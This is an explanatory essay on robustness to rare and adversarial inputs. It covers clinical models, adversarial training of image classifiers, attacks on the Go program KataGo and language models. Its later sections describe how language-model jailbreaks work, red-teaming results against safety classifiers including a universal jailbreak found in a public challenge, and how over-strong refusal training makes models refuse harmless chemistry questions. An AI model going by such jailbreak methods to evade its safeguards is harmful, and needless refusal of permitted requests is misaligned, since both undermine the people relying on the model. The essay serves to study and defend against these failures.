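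Cheon and colleagues demonstrate the method on predictions of reoffending, content moderation and tests of language models, so applying it to patients is still an extrapolation. In intensive care, the rules could specify that oxygen levels usually fall when breathing slows. Someone would have to specify by how much and how often, and the natural source is records of severe patients. Where those are scarce, doctors would have to estimate. The method also measures only whether predictions change, so judging whether they should change requires medical knowledge.

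Pias proposes three kinds of filter that would keep extreme cases away from the model, but does not test them. The simplest uses fixed rules to pick out patients with obviously dangerous signs before the model runs. Writing such rules for values that change over 48 hours takes a lot of work, but for high glucose a rule seems better than the penalty. The retrained model already flags almost everyone in that group, so a rule that flags them all would raise about the same number of alarms, and the original model, which ranks patients better, could still be used for everyone else.

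Another filter would detect patients whose records differ greatly from the training data and pass them to a doctor. Pias warns that a strict detector would pass on too many. The filter could help with very low glucose, where there are hardly any training examples. It would not have helped the bladder cancer model, because T1 patients made up 42% of the data and the misleading part was their recorded outcome, which a detector that checks only inputs would not use.

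Pias considers clinical language models the most promising filter, since they have probably learned from medical text facts such as that a very low coma score means a high risk of death. They would add knowledge from outside the hospital's records without anyone having to write down each rule. Pias adds that researchers must first measure how far such models can be trusted. Starting with the roughly 280 real patients with critically high glucose would take little effort, because their outcomes are known and a filter that flags everyone would be easy to spot.

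## Image classifiers and Go programs trained on adversarial inputs

Adversarial inputs are chosen to make a model fail, whereas severely ill patients are rare but not selected for that purpose. An attacker can alter a photograph so slightly that people barely notice, and a classifier that recognised the original will get the altered version wrong.

Adversarial inputs appear to be an extreme case of under-representation. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) point out that a classifier can do very well on ordinary photographs and still fail on adversarial ones, if adversarial images rarely occur naturally. The arithmetic is the same as for the 1% of severe patients, except that the share is close to zero. If missing inputs are the whole problem, training on adversarial inputs should solve it. Researchers have tried this with image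 classifiers and with programs that play Go.

### One round of adversarial training

Most of the image experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, such as horses, ships and cats. It has 50,000 photographs for training and 10,000 for testing. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, and under the usual rules an attacker may change every value by up to 8. Robust accuracy is the share of test photographs that a classifier still gets right after the attack.

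Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial inputs together with the correct answers. As a formula, it looks for the parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_j|\le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where $x$ is a photograph, $y$ its correct label, $\delta$ the attacker's change, $\varepsilon$ the largest change allowed to any colour value and $L$ the loss. Group DRO has the same minimax form, but its maximum runs over a few groups of patients, whereas this one runs over every permitted change to every photograph.

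Nobody can compute that maximum exactly, so the training procedure approximates it:

1. Take a photograph labelled "horse" and change its colour values at random, each by no more than 8.
2. Compute how the loss depends on each colour value, and move every value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull back any value that is now more than 8 away from the original.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been ten such moves.
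5. Adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss on the altered photograph, with the label still "horse".

The next attack starts from scratch against the adjusted network. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that an adversarial training step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

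Pias and colleagues used the same kind of gradient step to turn survivors' records into records of deteriorating patients. Their changes moved the correct label from "survives" to "dies", whereas the altered image of a horse should still be labeled a horse.

### Why robustness can need more data

In 2018, the best adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10 classified almost all of its training photographs correctly under attack, but only 47% of new ones. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of new photographs correctly. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that the network was overfitting, and that a dataset large enough for ordinary accuracy might be too small for robustness.

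They proved this for a simple model of data. Suppose, as an invented example, that every case has 10,000 measurements. In the first class each measurement averages either +1 or −1, and in the second class all the signs are reversed. Each measurement also has noise with a standard deviation of 5, so any single one is a poor guide to the class. A classifier can still learn from one training case of the first class by using its values as weights. It multiplies each new measurement by the matching weight, adds up the products and uses the sign of the total to choose the class. For new cases from the first class, the total averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so fewer than one in 10,000 is misclassified.

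Suppose an attacker shifts every measurement by 0.5, a tenth of the noise, in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight. The weights are mostly noise, with an average size of about 4.1, so the shifts lower the total by 0.5 × 4.1 × 10,000, or about 20,000, and the classifier gets nearly every case wrong. If the weights are instead the average of 25 training cases, much of the noise cancels and their average size falls to about 1.2. The same attack then lowers the total by only about 5,800, and the classifier gets nearly every case right.

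In this model, the number of training cases needed for robustness grows roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of measurements, while one case is enough for ordinary accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method can do much better. In their proof, one shift per class, computed from the training sample alone, raises the expected error of any classifier fitted to that sample to about one half, so the attacker doesn't need to study the classifier.

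The problem here is too little data rather than a missing group. None of the 25 cases is adversarial, and extra cases help because they make the weights less noisy. If the errors in predictions for patients are split into noise, bias and variance, the attacker is exploiting variance.

The amount of training data needed also depends on the form of the model. If the original measurements are all +1 or −1, a classifier can undo any shift smaller than 1 by first rounding each value to the nearer of the two, and a single training case is again enough. A similar step greatly reduced the number of images needed for robust training on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixels are mostly black or white. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where colours matter.

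### Unlabelled and generated photographs

Because labels are expensive, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) tested in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* whether unlabelled photographs could be used instead. They trained an ordinary classifier on the labelled photographs, used it to guess labels for 500,000 more, and then ran adversarial training on both sets.

| Training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under the strongest attack tried |
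|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, with the extra photographs | 96.4% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, without them | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Adversarial training, with them | 89.7% | 62.5% |

In the first row, more ordinary cases did not help the neural network until the training objective also changed, and then they added seven points. This rules out the simple reading of the theory that more ordinary cases are enough on their own, as they were in the invented example.

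The guessed labels worked almost as well as true ones. On photographs of house numbers, adding 531,000 images with guessed labels raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0%, compared with 86.4% for the true labels. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently found that unlabelled data gave over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled examples.

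Returns diminished quickly, though, with the first 100,000 photographs giving about half the gain of all 500,000. Carmon and colleagues warn that tuning difficulties make this trend hard to judge. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved that for some simple models, more data can make adversarially trained versions fall further behind standard ones in ordinary accuracy.

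RobustBench, a ranking of robust classifiers, lists the same network's robust accuracy as 59.53%, down from 62.5%. It uses AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The permitted changes to the images were the same, but the attacks were better. Any robust accuracy measured by attacking a network is therefore an upper limit on its true robust accuracy.

Bartoldson and colleagues used far more generated images. They trained their best network on 500 million samples, drawn from 300 million generated images and the 50,000 real ones. Its accuracy was 73.71% under AutoAttack, where the previous record was 71.07%, and 93.68% without an attack.

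The generators had learned from CIFAR-10, so their images add no new information, like patients generated from the original dataset alone. A network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained only on generated images still reached 71.7%, probably because the images kept it from memorising its training cases the way the 2018 network had.

Since then, *MeanSparse* (2024) has claimed to improve on the best robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 without any new data. It modifies a trained network to block small variations around the average values of its internal features. The record on CIFAR-10 thus still appears to be between 70% and 80%, while ordinary classifiers get more than 99% of unaltered photographs right. Robust networks also still do worse on unaltered photographs. *VanillaBench* (2026) found that, on CIFAR-10, they were 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same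 architecture.

### What the scaling curves predict

To find out how far more data and computing power could take this, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on generated datasets of different sizes and qualities. They fitted the loss under attack with

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images, and the other letters constants. Like the formula that Rolf and colleagues fitted to patient groups, it has terms that shrink with scale and a floor, $E$, that doesn't.

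Both $B$ and $E$ depend on how realistic the generated images are. In one version of the fit, the floor is 0.56 for images from one of the better generators and 0.48 for perfect ones. Even with unlimited slightly flawed images, the network would therefore perform worse than it could with perfect ones.

With perfect images, the curve levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, up to a billion times as many as the best network needed. On 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024, that would take about 3,000 years. This extrapolation could easily be off by a large factor, but it is strong evidence that scaling this particular method won't close the gap. Better architectures or algorithms could change the curve.

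The 90% limit is explained by the altered photographs rather than by a defect of neural networks. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 altered photographs that the best network had got wrong, and on average they got about 64% right. If they would also have recognised every photograph that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the photographs as invalid, because the attack had changed them so much that the original label no longer fitted. Some had become unrecognisable, and others clearly showed a different animal.

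Some of the photographs are invalid because their labels don't match what they show. No training set can teach a network to call a picture of a deer a horse, nor should it. Without the invalid photographs, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49%, still about 17 percentage points below the human estimate of 96.46%. Doubtful labels were also a problem for the test patients in the study by Pias and colleagues.

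However, three people from the same team are a small sample, and the attack doesn't explain all of their errors. They also made mistakes on the unaltered versions of these photographs, which accounts for three or four of the 9.5 points they fell short of a perfect score. The close match between their 90% and the curve's 90% may be partly luck.

### How a weak player beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of each other's stones by surrounding them completely. KataGo, the strongest openly available program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone head start. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) called this the first official series win against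 KataGo under such conditions, and Shin said he couldn't be confident of repeating it.

Far weaker players can beat the Go program KataGo if they know its weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program only against a frozen copy of KataGo. This attacker could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters. It trained only on its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

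The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game early. A simple rule about when KataGo may pass stopped this, so Wang and colleagues trained a second attacker. It led KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo didn't defend until it was too late. The second attacker was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won over 97% of games against KataGo searching at a superhuman level. It still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

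Amateurs can beat the attacker at Go, but human experts can copy its strategy to beat KataGo and several other top programs. The programs' strength in ordinary games evidently did not prevent this weakness. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) likewise found that, for models that read images and text, more computing time per answer can improve performance on ordinary inputs without improving it on adversarial ones.

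Self-play plausibly explains why the ring positions were missing. KataGo generates its training games by playing against itself, and games between two copies of the same strong player rarely lead to such positions. Further self-play therefore produces more games of the kind KataGo already handles. The weakness remained after training equivalent to over 15,000 days on a single graphics processor.

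### Training KataGo on the positions it lost

From December 2022, KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from handwritten positions based on the attack. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested the retrained KataGo in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The original attacker never beat it, but after the researchers trained the attacker further against the new version, its win rate rose to 92%. This extra training took 8% of the computing power used for the defence, and the winning strategy was a slight variant of the old one.

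They also tested two defences of their own. The first was iterated adversarial training, in which defender and attacker took turns training for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the improved defender. The second was a new program built around a vision transformer, a network that can compare distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's convolutional network works outwards from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that this might make it misjudge large rings.

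| Program | Attacker | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained, ring strategy | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New, different strategy | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained again, ring strategy | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
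| After nine rounds | Newly trained outside the rounds | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Newly trained outside the rounds | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Original, not retrained | 512 | 2.5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows are not all comparable, because attackers generally win less often when the program searches more. The three rows for 2023 and 2024 cover attacks by Tseng and colleagues, who first beat the December version of KataGo in two ways. KataGo's developer then added positions from both attacks to the training games, but Tseng and colleagues beat the May version with a larger ring.

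After the nine rounds, the final defender lost only a few percent of its games against the attackers it had trained on. The newly trained attacker hardly ever won once the defender searched 4,096 positions, whereas the original attacker had beaten the undefended KataGo 97% of the time at that level. But the attacker from the final round, trained with 26% as much compute as the defender, won 42% of games even when the defender searched 65,536 positions.

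Nearly all the successful attacks used some kind of ring. The rings differed in size, location and which stones were inside them, but a human who understands one can defend against the others about equally well. The program responded to each variation almost as if it were a new problem. A shortage of examples doesn't fully explain this, because every round of training included ring positions and the program still didn't learn the principle they have in common.

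The transformer experiment makes it unlikely that convolution is the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, or deep learning in general. But they did not train the transformer on ring positions, so it might learn the general principle from such examples more easily than KataGo did.

Newer evidence is anecdotal. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the Chinese champion Ke Jie said on a livestream in August 2026 that people can now beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing like a confused beginner. That fits the earlier results, but his remark doesn't establish that the method works against a current version of KataGo.

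### When the source of inputs adapts

The argument that these failures come from under-representation relies on results from fixed attacks. KataGo's training games lacked the ring positions, and after the developer added a small number of them, the original attacker stopped winning. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any attack that stays the same, and they think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust.

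An attacker, however, searches for the weaknesses that training missed. Suppose a program has 1,000 weaknesses and training repairs 990 of them. If opponents stumble on the 1,000 situations at random, the program now fails in only 1% of them. An attacker who tests them one after another needs about 91 attempts on average to find one of the remaining ten, and can then use it in every game. The attacker therefore needs about 90 times as many attempts as before the repair, but once one succeeds, the program fails as often as it did before.

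A hospital's mix of patients doesn't depend on which of them its model gets wrong, so a developer can measure the mix, collect the missing cases and expect the improvement to last until something else changes. An attacker looks for inputs the model gets wrong, so every repair changes the distribution of inputs. A test on the old attacks is then as poor a guide to performance on new ones as a test set from the training hospital is to performance at other hospitals.

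Adversarial training can help image classifiers even against an attacker that adapts. AutoAttack computes new changes for each network it tests, and adversarial training still raised accuracy from zero to over 70%. Defence is easier here than in Go because the attacker is limited in advance to changing each colour value by up to 8, and because ten quick gradient steps are enough to find a good attack during training. In the nine rounds of Go, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them, so the defender trained against only a handful of attackers. The advantage for images applies only within the fixed limit, and a classifier that withstands small colour changes may still fail when an attacker rotates the photograph.

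The quality of the attacks used in training also matters. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how much adversarial training spam classifiers of different sizes need to keep a strong attack's success rate at or below 10%. The computing power needed grew more slowly than model size, and was between about 0.03% and 0.3% of that used in the original training. But classifiers trained on a weaker attack, which inserts random text, never reached the target against the strong attack, whatever their size and even with more training inputs.

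Most tests of clinical models involve no attacker. An exception is the test by Pias and colleagues, who used gradient ascent to generate records of twelve deteriorating patients. Retraining the LSTM on those twelve records and testing it on them again would show little. A fairer test would be to run gradient ascent again on the retrained model and have doctors check that the new records still describe patients who could exist.

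For Go, Tseng and colleagues suggest finding attacks with much less computation, so that a defender can train against many more of them, or training the program against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of itself. Developers could also keep updating the program while people play against it. An opponent that changes between games would be harder to study than the frozen copy that every attacker in these experiments trained against.

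## Language models facing rare facts and unfamiliar harmful requests

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. They then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The training data at each stage can under-represent some cases. The model may never learn a fact that appears on only a few web pages, and it may answer a harmful request put in an unusual form even though it would refuse the same request in plain words. Unlike most people who ask about rare facts, people who disguise harmful requests are trying to make the model fail, so developers also face opponents who adapt, as in Go.

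### How often a fact has to appear

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how rarity affects knowledge by counting the training documents relevant to each of many trivia questions. A document was relevant to a question about Dante's birthplace, for example, if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of questions right when there were ten relevant documents and over 55% when there were 10,000.

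A thousandfold increase in documents therefore added about 30 percentage points, or an average of ten for each tenfold increase. If every tenfold increase adds the same amount, five times as much text of the same kind would add about seven points. Kandpal and colleagues also expect little from datasets five times larger. They expect little from different sources too, because facts that are rare in one collection are rare in the others. Across five collections, the rank correlations between the document counts were 0.87 to 0.97. Another web collection, like another hospital with the same mix of patients, would therefore add few examples of the rare cases.

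The counts of relevant documents are rough. When the researchers checked 300 of these documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, so a count of ten may mean about three documents that give the answer.

Two checks count against the explanation that questions about rare facts are simply harder. People given the supporting text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Removing those documents lowered accuracy considerably on questions about facts that had been common, but hardly changed it on questions about rare facts, which the model had mostly got wrong anyway.

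### Larger models and retrieval

Larger models remember more rare facts. For questions with fewer than 100 relevant training documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of its size. If that trend held, a model would need 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy, almost six million times as many as the largest BLOOM (the paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵, without explaining the difference). This estimate is now mostly of historical interest, because the models dated from 2022 or earlier and developers have since trained models on far more text.

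More recent work still finds a gap in accuracy between rare and common facts. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a study of copyright protection, had Llama 3.1 70B write biographies and checked the claims in them. Accuracy levelled off substantially lower for people rarely mentioned in texts than for people mentioned often. Llama 3.1 is from 2024, so the best current models may do better. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly agree on the accepted answers to common factual questions, so it uses rare facts as a harder test. Average accuracy on common questions would hide the remaining weakness on rare facts, just as a clinical model's average error hides its errors on a small group of patients.

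The errors can be hard to spot. *RPDR* (2026) notes that models tend to confuse rare facts with more popular ones, and the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they often give a fluent wrong answer instead of expressing uncertainty.

Retrieval is a more direct remedy than scale. A search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the question, so the model no longer has to remember the fact. When Kandpal and colleagues supplied the right paragraph themselves, the models did better on rare facts than on common ones. They then had BM25, a standard search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question, pick three paragraphs from Wikipedia. Accuracy on rare facts was no longer low, so the models could evidently use the information once they had it. Like recording hypoxia for patients with brain injuries, retrieval adds information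 about the case at hand instead of more past cases.

However, the search can also fail on rare subjects, for which BM25 found the right passage somewhat less often. Many newer systems use dense retrievers, neural networks that turn questions and passages into lists of numbers and pick the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. According to *With Argus Eyes* (2026), these work mainly for people, places and things that were common in their training data, and they do much worse than BM25 on simple questions about particular entities. A system that uses retrieval can therefore still fail for lack of data, but in the search program instead of the language model. *With Argus Eyes* proposes estimating in advance which entities the retriever will miss and changing the index to make them easier to find.

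### Rare diseases

Rare diseases are a practical test of language models because together they affect about one in ten Americans. *MIMIC-RD* (2026) used the hospital records of 145 real patients and found that the leading models of the time performed poorly at suggesting which rare disease a patient might have. According to the paper, earlier tests were flawed because they relied on idealised case studies, or on diagnostic codes that leave out many rare diseases. With 145 patients, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the test can show that performance is poor but can't separate models with similar scores.

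Targeted training data has helped language models diagnose rare diseases, at least with simulated patients. *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale* (2025) trained a model on conversations between patients and doctors, based on cases of 575 rare diseases generated by a medical expert system. The share of conversations in which the correct disease was among the model's top five suggestions rose from 56.7% to 74.1%. The expert system supplied medical knowledge from outside the language model, so these artificial cases could add information that SMOTE can't.

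But the test conversations were also simulated, and the expert system covered no common diseases, so the model never had to work out whether a patient had a rare disease at all, which is the harder part of a doctor's job. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) calls the early results in this field mixed and often contradictory. Its system combines a special collection of clinical texts with retrieval from a database that links genes, symptoms and diseases. It is still unclear whether targeted data closes the gap for real patients.

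These failures aren't direct evidence against using clinical language models as filters for extreme cases in intensive care, because such filters would rely on facts that are common in medical texts.

### Why refusals may not extend to unfamiliar requests

In safety training, developers show a model harmful requests with refusals as the correct answers. If nearly all of these requests are plain questions in English, the model could learn to refuse requests for harmful help, or to refuse requests that resemble the examples in style. Both rules give the same answers in training, but a model that learned the second might answer a harmful request written in a different form. If this explains why models answer unfamiliar harmful requests, the training examples cover too few forms, and adding more varied ones should reduce the failures.

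A rival explanation is that developers train the same model to follow instructions and to avoid harm, and these goals conflict for some requests. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the tested attacks this way, citing a 2023 paper by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt.

More examples alone might not settle a conflict between following instructions and avoiding harm. Suppose that the model in effect scores each possible reply on both. For a plain harmful request, complying scores 3 and refusing scores 5, so the model refuses. Another request makes the same demand in a way that raises the score for complying to 7, so the model complies, even though it classifies the request as harmful just as accurately. Training on more plain requests paired with refusals would teach the model nothing new, because it already refuses those.

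Developers could add training examples of the conflict itself, with refusal as the right answer. If this raises the points for every refusal by 60%, refusing now gets 8 points, enough for the model to refuse. But the same increase can make the model refuse a harmless chemistry question that looks slightly risky. If answering that question scores 3 points and refusing used to score 2, refusing now scores 3.2. Someone still has to decide how many of these mistaken refusals are acceptable, however much data is added.

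Both explanations may be right for different requests. The defences below don't distinguish between them very well, because they use a separate classifier to check the language model's input or output. The classifier only labels text as harmful or harmless, so it has no instructions to follow and no such conflict. If more data improves the classifier, then coverage matters for the classifier, but the language model may still have conflicting goals.

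### Adapting to a few observed attacks

An input that gets a model to give harmful help despite its safety training is called a jailbreak. Peng and colleagues tested how quickly a developer could block a new kind of jailbreak after seeing one successful example. They used six kinds of attack and three language models, each protected by a classifier that checks incoming requests. Their best method worked like this:

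1. Take one successful example of each kind of attack.
2. Have another language model write up to 1,000 variations on it that ask for different harmful things.
3. Train the classifier on the variations together with ordinary, harmless requests.
4. Set the classifier's threshold so that it refuses about as many harmless requests as before.

The success rate of further attacks of the same kinds fell by 99.6% on average. For variants that the researchers had kept out of training, it fell by 93.6%. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, but the increase might be larger on requests from other sources, because the classifier's training data included harmless requests from the same source as the test.

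Peng and colleagues also compared generated variations with copying, which is ordinary oversampling. When they repeated the observed examples until the training set was just as large, the attacks' average success rate across both test sets was 12%. With 1,000 generated variations per kind of attack, it was about 1.3%. Generated patients have produced weaker results, probably for two reasons. The language model that wrote the attack variations had learned from a vast amount of other text, so it added outside information. The labels were also mostly reliable because the researchers had asked for harmful requests, whereas a generated patient's outcome is a guess.

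This test used unseen variants that were fixed in advance. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the defence works may design new attacks around it. Rapid adaptation also requires the developer to notice a successful attack, and it comes too late if one harmful answer can cause a disaster.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

Developers can try to prepare for possible attacks before they happen. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, did this at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They started with a "constitution", a list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as how to produce restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers for every category. The researchers then translated and paraphrased these, put them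 in the styles of known jailbreaks, and added attacks written by a language model.

They trained two classifiers on the result. One checks the request, and the other checks the answer as the language model writes it and can stop it partway through. Listing permitted content matters as much as listing forbidden content, because without the permitted list the classifiers refuse too many harmless requests.

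The first version was very hard to break. In an estimated 4,720 hours of work, 183 active testers failed to find a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. But this version was unusable in practice because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The test didn't count refusals of ordinary requests, so even a classifier that refused everything would have passed.

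Sharma and colleagues therefore built a second version with a longer list of permitted content, more varied training data and smaller classifiers. They tested it on artificial jailbreaks, including strategies absent from its training data. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 86% of jailbreaks succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The refusal rate for ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points (19 of the 5,000 conversations tested), which was not statistically significant. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more computation. Larger training sets and more kinds of variation generally made the classifiers more robust, as the coverage explanation predicts.

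In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a system of this kind answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal. Anthropic points out that participants had two advantages over real attackers, an automatic grader that told them whether an answer was good enough and classifiers that stayed the same all week.

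Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, traced some of the remaining failures to the system's design. The old classifier for answers did not receive the request, and some answers look harmless without it. Training it on more answers would not have supplied that context. They replaced the two classifiers with one that evaluates the request and answer together, then reduced the computation the system needed in stages. In the final version, a linear probe, a very simple classifier, screens every conversation using numbers the language model has already computed. It passes about 5.5% of conversations to a larger classifier.

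| System | Computing cost, older system = 100 | Serious jailbreaks found / attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers (older system) | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer together | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

The drop in compute is the clearest improvement. The paper contrasts its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. Most of that difference seems to come from how the developers set the system up, since the older design refused only 0.073% in this comparison.

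The gain in robustness is less certain than it appears from the rates. At the older system's rate, testers would expect to find 3.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Testers found no universal jailbreak in the final version in 1,736 hours. They also found none in the two-stage version, but according to a footnote, outside experts later did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

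Training the probe on more than about a quarter of the available examples did not improve it, but changing the training loss and using all the layers of the language model did. Combining the probe with a larger classifier helped further, because their mistakes were less similar than those of two ordinary classifiers.

Other developers' systems have the same weakness. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. However, the expert time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the time rose from minutes to several hours. That much work would deter a casual user but would hardly hinder a determined group.

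### Failures too rare to appear in a test

If a model gives harmful answers at a rate $p$, a developer who tests it on 10,000 requests has a $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$ chance of seeing none. At a rate of one in a million, that chance is 99%, yet the model would give about 1,000 harmful answers in a billion uses.

The test does rule out high rates. If the true rate were 0.03%, a clean result would have only a 5% chance, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.03%. (The 299 draws in responsiveness testing come from the same formula.) But a rate of 0.03% would mean 300,000 harmful answers in a billion uses. The developer would need about three billion clean tests to show with the same confidence that a billion uses would produce fewer than one harmful answer on average.

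In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a limited test by measuring how likely each request is to cause a failure. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. The researchers call a request's chance of producing a harmful answer its elicitation probability. They can estimate it by sampling many answers or, for one particular harmful text, calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to words.

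Most of the risk often comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one request in $n$ reaches. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maximums, suggests that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are positive constants. Jones and colleagues fit them to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend the curve to larger numbers of requests.

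Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 requests, one in 100 reaches an elicitation probability of one in a million, and one in 1,000 reaches one in 10,000. With one answer per request, the developer would almost certainly see no failure. But from 100 to 1,000 requests, the negative log of this probability, $-\ln Q$, falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase, it will be 6.1 at 10,000 requests and 4.1 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests would then have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%, and somebody who repeated it 100 times would probably get a harmful answer.

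Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts by generating 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones because they make a model look safer than it is. This happened in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests.

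Most of these tests counted only one harmful text for each substance, so they missed answers that gave the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts in that experiment were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average.

The experiments tested the method over a factor of 1,000 at most, whereas the first example goes from 10,000 tests to a billion uses, a factor of 100,000. Jones and colleagues think the curve would extend further, but checking this would require millions or billions of requests. They also assume that the test requests come from the same distribution as requests in use, and that attackers don't adapt. A forecast based on familiar kinds of request could therefore be accurate for those and still miss a kind that the test didn't contain.
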